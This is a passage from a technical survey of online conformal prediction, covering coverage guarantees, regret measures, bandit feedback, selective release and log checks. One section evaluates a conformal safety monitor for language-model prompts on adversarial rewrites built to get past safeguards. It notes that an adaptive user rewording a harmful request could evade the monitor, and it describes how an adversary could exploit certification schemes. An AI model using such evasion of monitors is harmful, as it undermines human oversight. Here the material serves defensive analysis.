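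Ramalingam and colleagues offer a simpler method that drops the condition on thresholds. Each group has its own adjustment, and the threshold for an input is the sum of the adjustments of the groups it belongs to. After a miss, the learner raises each of those adjustments by γ(1 − α), and after a hit it lowers each by γα. A group's adjustment divided by γ is exactly the number of errors in that group above the target, so bounding the adjustments also bounds the errors. For 10 groups, a million rounds, scores between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.1, they prove that every group's error count stays within about 5,100 of its target. This limit grows like √T, while ACI's does not grow with T.

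This method needs neither a random draw nor a smooth adversary. In experiments by Ramalingam and colleagues, it reached the target coverage faster than MVP, and the adjustments stayed much smaller than the theorem allows. They conjecture a far better bound for groups with clear-cut membership but could not prove it. But the method doesn't rule out mixing full and empty sets, because its groups cannot depend on the threshold.

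Prediction sets can have correct coverage in every cell and still be uninformative. Suppose each candidate label's conformity score is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, regardless of the input. The set of labels that score at most 0.9 then covers the right answer 90% of the time in every group, always at the same threshold. With ten labels, the set contains nine on average. This learner resembles the ignorant forecaster with a perfect calibration record, and the problem shows only in the size of its sets.

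### Low regret without coverage

The threshold with the lowest total pinball loss is the one that covers at the target rate. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low regret on this loss is enough for coverage when the learner ignores the inputs and the scores are i.i.d. and neither too concentrated nor too thinly spread. A variant of one of their examples shows that low regret is not enough against an adversary.

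With a 90% target, the loss is 0.9 per unit when the threshold is too low and 0.1 per unit when it is too high. If the scores alternate between 0.5 and 1, and the learner sets thresholds of 0.49 and 0.99 in the same rounds, it misses in every round by 0.01.

| | Loss when the score is 0.5 | Loss when the score is 1 | Average loss | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner (0.49, then 0.99) | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0% |
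| Best fixed threshold (1) | 0.050 | 0 | 0.025 | 100% |

The learner has negative regret even though its prediction sets never cover the true answer. Its loss is small because it misses only narrowly, but coverage counts every miss equally. It has a lower loss than any fixed threshold because it can adjust its threshold as the scores rise and fall.

This can happen even with i.i.d. data if the learner sees each input before choosing its threshold. Suppose each input is equally likely to be type A, with a score of 0.5, or type B, with a score of 1. A learner that uses a threshold of 0.49 for A and 0.99 for B has the same average loss and never covers.

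A learner can also have low regret without its coverage approaching the target. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) discusses a case in which every score equals the same number S and the learner's threshold in round t is S + 1/√t. With a 90% target, the learner's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 20, but it covers in every round, so its coverage stays at 100%.

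Liu and colleagues show that a stricter measure, linearised regret, does imply coverage. It replaces each loss by a straight line with the same slope at the learner's threshold. The slope is −(1 − α) after a miss and α after a hit, so the slopes add up to the target number of errors minus the actual number. The linearised regret against a fixed threshold u is

Σ_t slope_t × (b_t − u),

where b_t is the learner's threshold. If errors exceed the target number by D, this expression contains the term u × D, which becomes very large for a large u. Errors well below the target have the same effect when u is negative. A learner that keeps its linearised regret low against every u must therefore keep D small. The learner in the table fails this test, with a linearised regret of 0.234 per round against u = 1. Ordinary gradient descent passes it, which connects ACI's coverage to a regret bound after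 all. But the cheating learner has perfect coverage too, so the measure still needs a companion that looks at the sets themselves.

### Swap regret and threshold-calibrated coverage

Swap regret measures regret separately on the rounds where the learner gave each answer, which removes the advantage of following the scores. In the table's example, the score was 0.5 in every round where the learner chose 0.49, so a threshold of 0.5 would have had no loss in those rounds. Likewise, a threshold of 1 would have had no loss in the rounds where the learner chose 0.99. The learner's swap regret is therefore 0.009 per round, and the total grows in proportion to T.

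Suppose that, in the rounds where the learner used a particular threshold, the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best threshold for those rounds is 0.9. A threshold that differs from it by g has coverage that differs from 90% by g, and its average loss is higher by g²/2. If the learner's regret on those n rounds is R, then g²/2 equals R/n, so

coverage gap = √(2R/n).

With a regret of 50 over 10,000 such rounds, the gap is 10 percentage points, and with a regret of 0.5 it is one point. Ramalingam and colleagues prove a general version that allows other score distributions and a finite grid of thresholds. They also prove a converse, that coverage close enough to the target at every threshold implies low swap regret, so the two conditions are nearly equivalent. Measuring swap regret within each group gives the combined guarantee by group and threshold.

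Smoothness must hold here for the scores at each threshold separately. If every score is 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 has no regret and always covers, but a threshold of 0.4999 has almost no regret and never covers. An operator can check the condition only afterwards, by plotting the logged scores for each threshold, and an adversary who knows about it can break it on purpose.

Pinball loss penalizes full sets only slightly. With evenly spread scores, the full set adds only 0.005 per round to the loss of the ideal 90% set, while the empty set adds 0.405. The regret of a learner that over-covers can therefore look nearly ideal for a long time.

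### Aiming for narrow sets as well

To rule out uninformative sets, a guarantee must also constrain their size. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2026) uses Blackwell's theorem for games with vector payoffs. The payoff in each round records whether the set missed the true value and how long the set was.

The first step is to reduce the problem to a game with finitely many moves. Suppose there are 99 scored examples, which stay fixed. The learner picks an error level from 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1. Each outcome has a number, the lowest level at which the prediction set misses it, so the learner misses if its level is at least that high. An outcome that exactly matches the model's forecast gets 1, and one further off than all 99 past errors gets 0.01. If the data are exchangeable and no scores tie, the outcome's number is equally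 likely to be any of 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1.

In each round, a calibrated forecaster predicts the probability of each of the 100 numbers, and the learner picks the highest level whose predicted chance of a miss is at most 10%. If the forecast gives all the numbers equal probability, the learner picks 0.10 and gets the ordinary conformal set. After a shift in the data, the forecast may give numbers up to 0.03 a total probability of 10%, and the learner then picks 0.03. If the number 0.01 alone has more than a 10% chance, the learner has to pick 0, which gives the widest set.

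In the long run, the error rate is at most α, and the average length is at most a bound that depends on the data. For exchangeable data, this bound is essentially the ordinary conformal length. After a single shift to a new distribution, it is the length needed for that distribution. The learner does not need to know which case applies. Against an unrestricted adversary, the bound is the length of the widest set, so it guarantees nothing useful about length. Principato and Stoltz cite a 2026 proof by Vaidehi Srinivas that no useful length guarantee is possible in that case without further assumptions. The method also needs a known cap on the size of the model's errors, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds.

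Liu and colleagues turn coverage into an investment problem. Imagine two stocks. One pays 1/α per unit invested after a miss and nothing after a hit, and the other pays 1/(1 − α) after a hit and nothing after a miss. The learner starts with a wealth of 1 and invests a fraction λ_t in the first stock, where

λ_t = (misses so far + ½)/t.

Its prediction set extends b_t on either side of the model's forecast, where

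b_t = max{0, wealth × (λ_t − α)/(α(1 − α))}.

With α = 0.1, the half-width b_1 is 4.44. If the first four rounds are hits, b_2 to b_5 are 0.93, 0.34, 0.12 and 0. A miss in round 5 raises the half-width to 0.69. So the set has a positive width only while the adjusted error rate λ_t is above the target. If misses continue, wealth multiplies and the sets widen quickly, so the method needs no step size.

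This method comes from the universal portfolio algorithm, which ends up with nearly as much wealth as the best fixed split between the stocks. If scores are at most 1, the coverage error after 10,000 rounds with α = 0.1 is at most about 1.7 percentage points. If scores can be as large as 1,000, this bound rises only to about 2.2 points, while the bound for gradient descent with the same step size would grow about a thousandfold.

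The theorem bounds the coverage error but not the width. The evidence on width comes from experiments with stock prices, electricity demand and simulated scores. On American Express stock, the method produced smaller sets on average than several rivals at every realised coverage between 75% and 95%. The data in these experiments were not adversarial, and Liu and colleagues say such methods are extremely difficult to test properly because each one would need its own adversarial sequence.

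### Decaying steps and the limit at one half

*Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* proves that even with i.i.d. data and a fixed model, a threshold update with a constant step size keeps returning to empty prediction sets and to sets that contain every possible outcome, however long it runs.

The theorem does not specify how often full or empty sets occur. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, γ is 0.05 and the threshold is at its ideal value of 0.9. Three misses in a row raise it to 1.035, and the next set contains every answer. The chance of three such misses is 0.1 × 0.055 × 0.01, or about one in 18,000. To produce an empty set, the threshold would have to fall to 0 in steps of 0.005 while misses became more and more likely. The chance of this is below one in 10^80, so only full sets are a practical concern in this example.

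The remedy is to shrink the step over time. If it shrinks slightly faster than 1/√t, the threshold converges to the true quantile on i.i.d. data with a fixed model, so coverage in each round approaches the target. The worst-case guarantee still holds but is weaker. With scores between 0 and 1 and a step of t^(−0.6), the coverage error is at most 5 percentage points after 10,000 rounds and 0.8 points after a million. With a constant step of 0.05, it is at most 0.2 points after 10,000 rounds.

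Small steps also make the learner slow to react. By round one million, the step is about 0.00025. If the scores then jump from 0.5 to 0.9, the learner misses about 1,770 times in a row before its threshold catches up, compared with 9 for a constant step of 0.05. An operator can reset the step to a larger value when the data seem to have changed, but the bound on coverage error then grows with the number of resets.

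Gui and colleagues require the error count to stay within κT^(1−ρ) of its target. How much performance a method loses on i.i.d. data by meeting this worst-case guarantee depends on ρ. An ideal method on i.i.d. data misses independently with probability α, so its error count typically differs from the target by about √(α(1−α)T) through chance, which is 300 for α = 0.1 and a million rounds. If the permitted deviation is much larger than 300, the ideal method almost never reaches it. If it is much smaller, the ideal method would repeatedly break the guarantee, so the learner has to depart from that method.

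The same reasoning gives the number of departures. A count that follows a random walk and must stay within ±w of its target needs corrections at a rate proportional to 1/w. If w = κT^(1−ρ), the number of corrections over T rounds is proportional to T^ρ. Learning the quantile from data already causes about √T disagreements with the ideal method, so the corrections matter only when ρ exceeds 1/2.

For a million rounds and κ = 0.5, the figures are as follows. The last two columns ignore constant factors.

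| ρ | Permitted deviation in the error count | Disagreements, best possible method | Disagreements, decaying steps with the same ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7,900 | 1,000 | 7,900 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 0.7 | 32 | 15,800 | 126,000 |

A method can therefore match the rate of split conformal prediction on i.i.d. data and still have a guarantee against every adversary when ρ is at most 1/2, but not when ρ is larger. The best method is split conformal prediction with the overrides described earlier. Decaying steps do worse for every ρ between 0 and 1 because the threshold keeps moving after each round. Their κ is larger than 0.5, but that affects only the constants.

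At ρ = 1 and κ = 0.5, that method behaves almost like the cheating learner. The error count has to stay within half an error of its target, so with α = 0.1 the method must output a full or empty set in nine rounds out of ten, and the model affects the set only in the remaining one. A stricter long-run guarantee is therefore not always better. However, Gui and colleagues measure only hits and misses and leave set size to later work.

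### What to check in a log

An operator can detect most of these faults from a log that records, for each round, the input's groups, the threshold, the size of the prediction set and whether the set contained the true answer.

**Set sizes** come first, because coverage figures cannot expose the cheating learner and sizes do not require knowing the outcomes. The average alone can mislead. Liu and colleagues report these results for a 95% target on American Express stock:

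| Method | Coverage | Longest run of misses | Average size | Median size | 90th percentile of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal portfolio | 93.2% | 4 | 14.8 | 11.5 | 32.3 |
| Earlier betting method (KT) | 92.0% | 15 | 16.9 | 12.9 | 32.5 |
| ACI that tunes its own step (DtACI) | 95.6% | 6 | infinite | 12.6 | infinite |
| Gradient descent, tuned in hindsight | 94.8% | 3 | 16.4 | 13.8 | 32.3 |

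DtACI has good coverage and an ordinary median set size, but at least a tenth of its sets are infinite. A single infinite set makes the average infinite, so it takes the upper percentiles to show that such sets are common. Set sizes are comparable only between methods with similar coverage. The universal portfolio's sets are narrower partly because it missed 6.8% of the time instead of 5%.

The share of full and empty sets should be close to zero for a method that relies on its model. A spike of full sets can hide poor coverage elsewhere. If half the sets are full and the rest cover 80% of the time, overall coverage is 90%, so the operator should also compute coverage without the full and empty sets. It also helps to count sets that are effectively full, such as nine labels out of ten or a temperature range of 80 degrees. Misses at regular intervals, say every tenth round, suggest that the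 feedback rule is producing the coverage and the model is contributing little.

**Coverage in sliding windows** reveals errors that bunch in time. At a 10% target, a window of 500 rounds should contain about 50 misses, give or take 7. Liang and colleagues explain why measuring from a single starting point isn't enough. If coverage is 100% for 1,000 rounds and 80% for the next 1,000, the running average ends at the 90% target, but the second half has 200 misses where about 100 are expected, give or take 9.5. They therefore scan many starting points and divide each window's excess misses by the square root of its length, so that long and short windows are comparable. With thousands of windows, some will look bad by chance, so the alarm threshold has to be higher than for a single window. The threshold in their proof is too cautious for this purpose, since near round 10,000 it would take about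 7,500 misses in a row to exceed it.

A report of coverage by group should give the number of rounds next to each percentage. In a group with 200 rounds and a 10% miss target, the expected number of misses is 20, with a standard deviation of about 4, so 24 misses could easily be chance but 40 indicate a fault. Among 50 groups, two or three will be more than two standard deviations off by chance. If one group stays under-covered while over-coverage in the others balances it, the method is applying a single threshold to inputs of unequal difficulty.

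**Coverage by threshold** is the coverage within each of, say, ten buckets of rounds, sorted from the narrowest sets to the widest. It should be about the same in every bucket. If it rises from 60% in the first bucket to 100% in the last, the overall coverage is an average over sets that are too narrow and sets that are too wide. Feedback rules are prone to this because the threshold depends partly on recent luck.

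**The longest run of misses** matters most when errors in quick succession do more harm than the same errors spread out. If misses are independent with a probability of 10%, a run of four is normal in 10,000 rounds, a run of five has less than a 10% chance, and a run of ten should almost never happen. In the stock test, KT's run of 15 stands out even though its coverage is only about one point below the universal portfolio's. The thresholds just before a run help identify its cause. If they drifted down during a quiet period, the learner had become overconfident, as it does against an adversary that waits. If they were at their usual level and then rose slowly throughout the run, the data changed abruptly and the step size was too small.

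## Keeping the guarantee when outcomes are only sometimes revealed

ACI's guarantee comes from adding up its updates, and the learner can update correctly only if it knows whether it missed. Unreported errors never enter the sum, so the proof does not limit how many occur.

Suppose reviewers check 5,000 of a system's 10,000 answers, and the learner updates only after those. With a 10% target and γ = 0.005, ACI makes at most 521 errors in the checked rounds. An adversary that knows which rounds the reviewers skip can choose an outcome outside the prediction set in nearly every one of them. These misses never widen the sets, because the outcomes aren't revealed to the learner. The true error rate then approaches 55%, while the rate in the checked rounds is about 10%.

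Guessing the missing outcomes doesn't help much. If the learner counts every unseen outcome as a hit, the sets shrink until they are almost empty over a long stretch without feedback, just as they do over a long run of easy outcomes. If it counts every unseen outcome as a miss unless it gave the full set of possible answers, the limit on excess errors still holds, because the recorded errors can only overstate the true ones. But when half the outcomes are hidden, at least half of the sets narrower than the full set count as errors. Recorded errors can make up only about 10% of all rounds, so at most about one set in five can be narrower than the full set.

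What a better method can do depends on the feedback the learner gets. In some systems, the learner is told whether each answer was right but not what the right answer was. In others, it is told nothing unless the operator pays for a label.

### Treating each threshold as a bandit arm

Consider a program that gives a doctor a shortlist of diagnoses. If the right one is on the list, the doctor picks it and the program learns the answer. Otherwise the program learns only that the list missed. This is semi-bandit feedback, and Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, design a method for it that allows an adaptive adversary. They restrict the threshold to K evenly spaced values and treat each value as an arm of an adversarial bandit, a repeated choice in which the learner normally sees only the loss of the arm it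 picked. Their algorithm builds on EXP3.P, a variant of EXP3:

1. The learner draws a threshold at random, usually in proportion to weights based on past losses and occasionally with equal probabilities, so that every threshold gets tried.
2. It issues the prediction set and finds out whether the set covers.
3. After a hit it knows the right answer, so it can work out what every threshold would have lost. After a miss it knows that all thresholds with narrower sets would have missed too. For the wider ones it uses a stand-in loss, which is slightly lower the wider the set.
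4. It updates the weights, with a correction for how likely it was to see each loss.

With a 10% target, a miss costs 0.91 and a hit 0.19. A small adjustment favours narrow sets and fades as the horizon grows.

Yang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret per round shrinks like √(K ln K / T). They then derive a bound on the miss rate, but the argument as printed has a gap. The bound includes an extra term, and part of that term equals the miss rate minus the target, which is the quantity the bound is supposed to limit. The evidence that this part shrinks is experimental.

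A more direct argument does give a guarantee. The widest set never misses, so its loss is about 0.19 in every round, and the learner's loss is 0.72 higher than that whenever it misses. If the learner misses M times, its regret against the widest set is about 0.72M, apart from the size adjustments. The miss rate must therefore approach zero if regret grows more slowly than T. This is safer than the 10% target, but the sets end up too wide.

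The bound is also loose for realistic numbers of rounds. The main test, on image labels, used 200 thresholds, 50,000 rounds and a 15% target miss rate. With these settings, the leading term of the regret bound alone allows a miss rate of about 60%. In 50 runs, the method's actual miss rate approached the target, even when the scoring rule kept changing. Its sets were wider than those of MVP, Bastani and colleagues' method, which had access to every label.

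ACI is a strong alternative to the bandit method in this setting. Its direct threshold update only needs to know whether the prediction set contained the true outcome, which semi-bandit feedback always reveals, and its error bound shrinks like 1/T on every sequence of outcomes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the version with decaying step sizes needs only the same information. The bandit method is therefore worth using only if it produces smaller sets, and its coverage theorem does not bound their size.

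### Combining the ACI rule with bandit learning

*Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) uses ACI to maintain coverage and bandit learning only to keep costs down. The learner receives feedback on whether its choice succeeded and, in the main version, what the choice cost, but it never needs the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, a ride-hailing service contacts several drivers about a request and may learn only whether the request found a match.

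In the main version, each of n possible ways of choosing a set is an arm. The learner estimates every arm's success rate and cost, and its estimates are optimistic for arms with few trials. It also keeps a penalty for failure and picks the arm that looks best under the current penalty. It raises the penalty by γ(1 − α) after a failure and lowers it by γα after a success. A run of failures therefore pushes the learner towards safer, higher-cost arms.

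The price plays the same role as α(t) in ACI's proof, so keeping it within bounds keeps the error count close to its target. This step needs special rules at the extremes of the price. After T rounds, the error rate is within order 1/√T of the target on every path, which is about one percentage point after 10,000 rounds if constants are ignored.

The bound on cost is weaker, because it holds only in expectation and only for i.i.d. inputs. The learner's extra cost over the best policy that knows the distribution grows like √(nT log(nT)). Gollapudi and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no method can guarantee both coverage and low cost on every sequence, even when it sees all the outcomes. They also analyse a simpler version that moves a single threshold by the ACI rule without using the costs. Its extra cost grows like T^(3/4) if the success rate and the cost vary regularly with the threshold.

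### Paying for labels on random rounds

Both methods need feedback on whether each answer was right, but a safety monitor that passes a prompt as harmless may never get it. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies this harder case. In each round the learner either issues a prediction set and gets no feedback, or requests the right answer and issues no set. Each request counts as a miss, so the learner cannot reach its coverage target by requesting the answer every round.

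Their method, online conformal prediction with queries (OCPQ), uses a classifier that gives each label a probability. A threshold m between 0 and 1 admits every label whose probability is within m of the highest one, so m = 0 gives only the top label and m = 1 gives all of them. The method works as follows:

1. With probability ε, the learner buys the label.
2. Otherwise, it draws one of K thresholds at random, favouring those with high estimated rewards, and issues the set.
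3. After buying a label, it works out the reward R that each threshold would have earned. A miss earns 0 and a hit earns 1 − m(1 − β), where β is a setting chosen by the operator. The full set always earns β.
4. It adds 1 − (1 − R)/ε to each threshold's running total after a purchase, and 1 to every total after any other round.

The last step makes the totals correct on average. Suppose ε is 5% and a threshold's reward is 0.9. A purchase changes the threshold's total by 1 − 0.1/0.05 = −1, and each of the other 95% of rounds adds 1, so the average change is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, which equals the reward.

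Because the adversary in this model is oblivious, the rounds whose outcomes the learner requests are a fair sample of all rounds, and the adversary cannot hide failures in the others.

With ε = T^(−1/3), the expected regret is at most T^(2/3)(2√(ln K) + 1). The step from regret to coverage is short. Always using the full set would earn βT, so the learner earns at least βT minus its regret. No round earns more than 1, and only a covered round earns anything, so the number of covered rounds is at least as large as the total reward. Dividing by T gives

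expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln K) + 1)/T^(1/3).

For a million rounds and six thresholds, the learner requests about 10,000 labels, and its expected coverage is at most 3.7 percentage points below β. Skalse and colleagues also prove a version that holds with high probability but allows a larger shortfall.

Regret of order T^(2/3) is the best possible in this game, except when β is 1. With full feedback, Hedge achieves regret of order √T. Using the input to decide when to request labels does not improve the worst-case rate. If labels arrive up to n rounds late, the learner can run n copies of the algorithm in turn. This multiplies the regret bound by n^(1/3), so a delay of eight rounds doubles it.

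Skalse and colleagues leave adaptive adversaries as an open problem, so the theorem does not cover a user who keeps rewording a harmful request until the monitor passes it.

### A test on language-model safety monitoring

Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for language models that includes ordinary prompts and adversarial ones, which are rewritten to get past a safeguard. The task has 14 classes, one for safe prompts and 13 for kinds of risk. They trained the classifier, a small language model called DistilBERT, on ordinary prompts only. On a separate test set, its accuracy was 0.785 for ordinary prompts and 0.591 for adversarial ones.

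The monitor then ran on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 6,404 adversarial prompts as two separate streams, ten times each. It requested labels in about 4.9% of the ordinary rounds (roughly 420 labels per run) and 5.4% of the adversarial rounds (roughly 345). The table gives results for the adversarial stream with β = 0.75. The floors come from substituting T = 6,404 and the number of thresholds into the two theorems.

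| Thresholds | Observed coverage | Average set size, out of 14 | Proved floor on expected coverage | Proved floor with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.6% | 5.75 | 54% | 3% |
| 64 | 72.1% | 2.99 | 48% | none |

The observed coverage is more than 20 points above the floor on expected coverage, and the 95% floor for a single run is close to useless. With eight thresholds, it would take about 470,000 prompts to bring the floor on expected coverage within 5 points of β, and about 14 million to do the same for the 95% floor. Adding thresholds makes the sets much smaller in practice but lowers the proved floor.

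Purchased rounds count as misses in these figures. Excluding those rounds, the monitor covered about 82% of the prompts it answered when it used eight thresholds and 76% when it used 64.

Skalse and colleagues also compared OCPQ with ACI, which saw every label and started with 2,141 labelled ordinary prompts. As expected, ACI gave smaller sets at similar coverage, but they call the gap surprisingly small given that OCPQ saw only about one label in twenty.

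The test is easier than the theorem's worst case because the prompts in each stream came in random order, so each stream behaved like draws from a fixed collection. The rewrites were adversarial, but nobody arranged their order or reacted to the monitor. This probably explains much of the gap between the observed coverage and the floor. Coverage counts all misses equally, whether the monitor labels a privacy risk as misinformation or passes a dangerous request as safe.

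### Releasing only some answers

Some operators care only about the answers they act on. Suppose a system sorts cases into two classes and acts only when its prediction set contains a single label. A set with both labels always includes the correct one, so apart from empty sets, all the errors occur when the system acts. If ACI holds the overall error rate at 10% and half the sets contain both labels, the error rate among the cases it acts on can be 20%.

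*Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by updating the threshold only in selected rounds, so that the telescoping sum counts only the errors in those rounds. The resulting bound on the error rate among selected rounds holds for every sequence. It requires that, at a high enough threshold, the prediction set contains every answer or the system stops acting. It also assumes that the label arrives after each decision.

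Like ACI's, that guarantee concerns an average in the long run. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, aim for a limit that holds at every moment. Their example is a hospital whose contract says that at most 5% of the answers released by its language model may fail an automatic check. A verifier passes or fails each answer, and the method decides which ones to release:

1. The model answers each question five times, and the share of answers that agree gives a confidence score.
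2. For each of 15 candidate confidence cut-offs, the method keeps an imaginary betting account that starts at 1. The account grows when an answer that meets the cut-off passes the check, and shrinks when one fails.
3. When an account reaches a preset level, the method certifies its cut-off as safe.
4. It releases an answer if the confidence score meets the most permissive certified cut-off, and withholds it otherwise.

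If a cut-off lets through too many failures, its account cannot grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the account has at most a 1 in 600 chance of ever reaching 600. With a 20% limit and a 5% overall allowance for false certification, 600 is the level needed for certification, and an account needs a little over 100 passes in a row to reach it. One failure shrinks the account by about a quarter. With a 5% limit, the bets are so small that it takes about 2,300 passes, which is why the method starts its accounts on earlier calibration data.

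Khosravi and Huo prove that, with high probability, the error rate among the N answers released so far never exceeds the limit by more than an amount of order 1/√N. This guarantee is statistical, not adversarial, because it assumes that the model and its scores are fixed before each verdict arrives and that loosening the cut-off never lowers the chance of failure. Unless an explicit allowance is made for drift, it also assumes that the most permissive safe cut-off does not become stricter while a certificate is in force.

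An adversary can break the last condition by sending easy questions until the method certifies a permissive cut-off, then sending questions that the model answers confidently and wrongly. The basic version never withdraws a certificate, so it would keep releasing those answers. A second version starts again at scheduled times and needs roughly 100 to 400 rounds after each restart to certify a cut-off.

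The method also needs the verifier to check withheld answers. If the verifier checks only released answers, the guarantee still holds, but the method can't move to a more permissive cut-off. The guarantee also holds if the verifier checks a random fraction of rounds, but checking one answer in ten makes the bound on the expected time to certify a cut-off ten times as large.

Khosravi and Huo counted the runs in which the error rate among released answers ever went above the limit. For their method, the count was 0 of 480 on eight sets of questions from fields such as medicine, law and finance, 0 of 100 in live tests where the model kept training, and 0 of 160 in tests with deliberately awkward orderings. The live runs had a burn-in of 500 rounds, a starting period that such counts normally leave out. Leaving it out matters because a run whose first released answer fails has an error rate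 of 100% at that moment. Many runs reshuffled the same questions, so they are not hundreds of independent deployments.

In the 480 runs, conformal risk control, which sets its threshold once from held-out data, never broke the limit either, but it released nothing in 26 of the 48 settings. NEX-Conf, which reweights past data to allow for drift, broke the limit in 142 runs. The other two tests included these methods as well as Learn then Test, another method that calibrates once:

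| Method | Live test: settings where no run broke the limit, of 4 | Live test: lowest share of answers released | Awkward orderings: runs that broke the limit, of 160 | Awkward orderings: settings with nothing released, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 4 | 52.0% | 0 | 9 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 2.8% | 36 | 9 |
| Learn then Test | 4 | 14.2% | 40 | 10 |
| NEX-Conf | 1 | 79.8% | 99 | 0 |
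| ACI | 1 | 90.7% | 135 | 0 |
| Fixed threshold | 2 | 66.1% | 136 | 0 |
| Release everything | 0 | 100% | 160 | 0 |

ACI does badly here partly because it guarantees only a long-run average over all rounds, while the test counts any moment when the rate among released answers is too high.

Khosravi and Huo claim that only their method keeps to the limit and still releases answers in every setting. The live results support this, but the last column of the table contradicts it. In 9 of the 16 settings under the awkward orderings, their method kept to the limit by withholding every answer.

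## Reading what a long-run bound says about one failure

An operator who sets a target error rate of one in a thousand accepts about a thousand errors in a million rounds. Adding up ACI's updates gives a bound on how far the count can be from that target. With α = 0.001, a step size γ of 0.005 and a starting level of 0.001, the two-sided bound of Gibbs and Candès keeps the count within 200.8 of the target, so between 800 and 1,200. As before, the bound on excess errors is much tighter: at most (0.001 + 0.005)/0.005, or 1.2, above the target, so the learner makes at most 1,001 errors.

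This is a good record for a courier that misdelivers parcels, but the same guarantee permits a thousand toxic gas releases at a chemical plant where an error can cause one.

### Errors that the rule requires

The bound also guarantees at least 800 errors, which few operators would want. Suppose every outcome matches the model's forecast exactly. Each hit raises α(t) by 0.000005, and after about 199,800 hits α(t) passes 1. The learner then outputs the empty set, which misses, and the miss lowers α(t) by 0.004995. After 999 more hits, α(t) is above 1 again and the learner outputs another empty set. Over a million rounds, the learner makes about 800 errors on data it could have predicted without any.

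An empty set is easy to notice, but the same feedback does more harm when it sets how much risk a machine takes, as in the controllers of Lekeufack and colleagues. If a vehicle's controller targets one collision per thousand trips, each trip without a collision makes the next one slightly faster. The speed goes up until collisions happen at the target rate or the vehicle reaches its top speed.

The cap described earlier, which stops α(t) from rising above the target, removes the lower limit on the number of errors but keeps the upper one. A smaller step has the same effect over a limited horizon. With γ = 0.0005, α(t) would need about two million hits to reach 1, so nothing forces an error in the first million rounds, and the error count can still exceed its target by at most 3.

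*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) studies a stricter one-sided rule. After every round t, on every sequence, the number of misses so far must be at most αt, rounded down. Liu's example is a factory inspector who predicts which faults a part might have and must correct each omission immediately. The correction budget starts at zero and gains one unit for every ten parts. The inspector can save unused budget but can't use future budget early, so an omission at the fourth part breaks the rule even if there are no omissions afterwards. With α = 0.1, the first nine prediction sets must contain every possible label, and with α = 0.001, the first 999 must.

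A guard can be added to any method to enforce the quota by giving the full set whenever one more miss would exceed the limit. Liu tested it on California house prices with two prediction models. ACI alone exceeded the quota in every run, by up to 12 errors. Adding the guard removed every violation and made the intervals 2.9% longer on average with one model and 4.1% longer with the other.

Some of this extra set size is unavoidable. Even a learner given the data's exact distribution, with a miss probability of exactly α in each round, will sometimes exceed the quota by chance, so it has to widen some sets to prevent that. Liu proves that, for i.i.d. data and under regularity conditions, the smallest possible extra set size over T rounds grows like log T if only the total at a known final round matters, and like T^(1/3) if the expected extra size has to stay small at every round.

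The methods that achieve these rates bring the forced errors back, however. Liu's Counting method considers every sequence of hits and misses that obeys the quota and has used all of it by the last round. In each round it misses with a probability equal to the share of those sequences in which a miss comes next. It always spends the whole quota, if necessary by giving empty sets. Liu's Barrier method doesn't need to know the last round, and keeps the unused part of the quota below a ceiling of about t^(1/3). For α = 0.001 and a million rounds, the limits are:

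| Method | Most errors | Fewest errors |
|---|---|---|
| ACI, γ = 0.005 | 1,001 | 800 |
| ACI, γ = 0.0005 | 1,003 | 0 |
| ACI, γ = 0.005, with α(t) capped at 0.001 | 1,001 | 0 |
| Capped ACI with the quota guard | 1,000 | 0 |
| Barrier | 999 | 897 |
| Counting | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A one-sided guarantee doesn't ensure that the algorithm avoids deliberate errors, so an operator has to check how the algorithm behaves after a long run of hits.

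Gui and colleagues measure the drawback differently, by counting the rounds in which a method departs from an ideal one on i.i.d. data. When the upper and lower limits on the error count differ, the looser of the two determines how fast that number grows. A tight upper limit therefore doesn't make it grow faster, as long as the lower limit allows for ordinary chance variation, which is about √T.

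### Targets close to zero

An operator worried about a single failure will naturally choose a very small α, but ACI then responds to a miss by giving the full set for many rounds. With α = 0.001 and γ = 0.005, one miss takes α(t) from 0.001 to −0.003995. Each hit restores only 0.000005, so the learner gives the full set for the next 799 rounds. If it misses again as soon as α(t) is back at 0, the full sets last for 999 rounds. If the fallback for a full set is to stop a production line, one miss stops it for about 800 items.

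Small target error rates also require a lot of data. Split conformal prediction needs at least 999 scored examples to give a finite threshold for α = 0.001, and 999,999 for one in a million. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that regulators often demand such levels for high-impact events, and that with too few examples the standard method returns an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity, which meets the coverage requirement but has no practical use.

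The quantile rule of Gibbs and Candès avoids infinite intervals by using the largest past score. But with 100 exchangeable examples, a new score exceeds that maximum about once in 101 rounds, ten times the target miss rate of 0.001. The feedback can bring the miss rate down to the target only by outputting the full set in about nine rounds out of ten.

The starting level also matters, because the learner corrects a bad start by making errors. Gibbs and Candès analyze an average case in which one fixed level, α*, would give exactly the target error rate. By the time the learner settles at α*, it has made about (α(1) − α*)/γ more errors than the target allows. If it starts at 0.1, α* is 0.05 and γ is 0.005, that is about ten extra errors.

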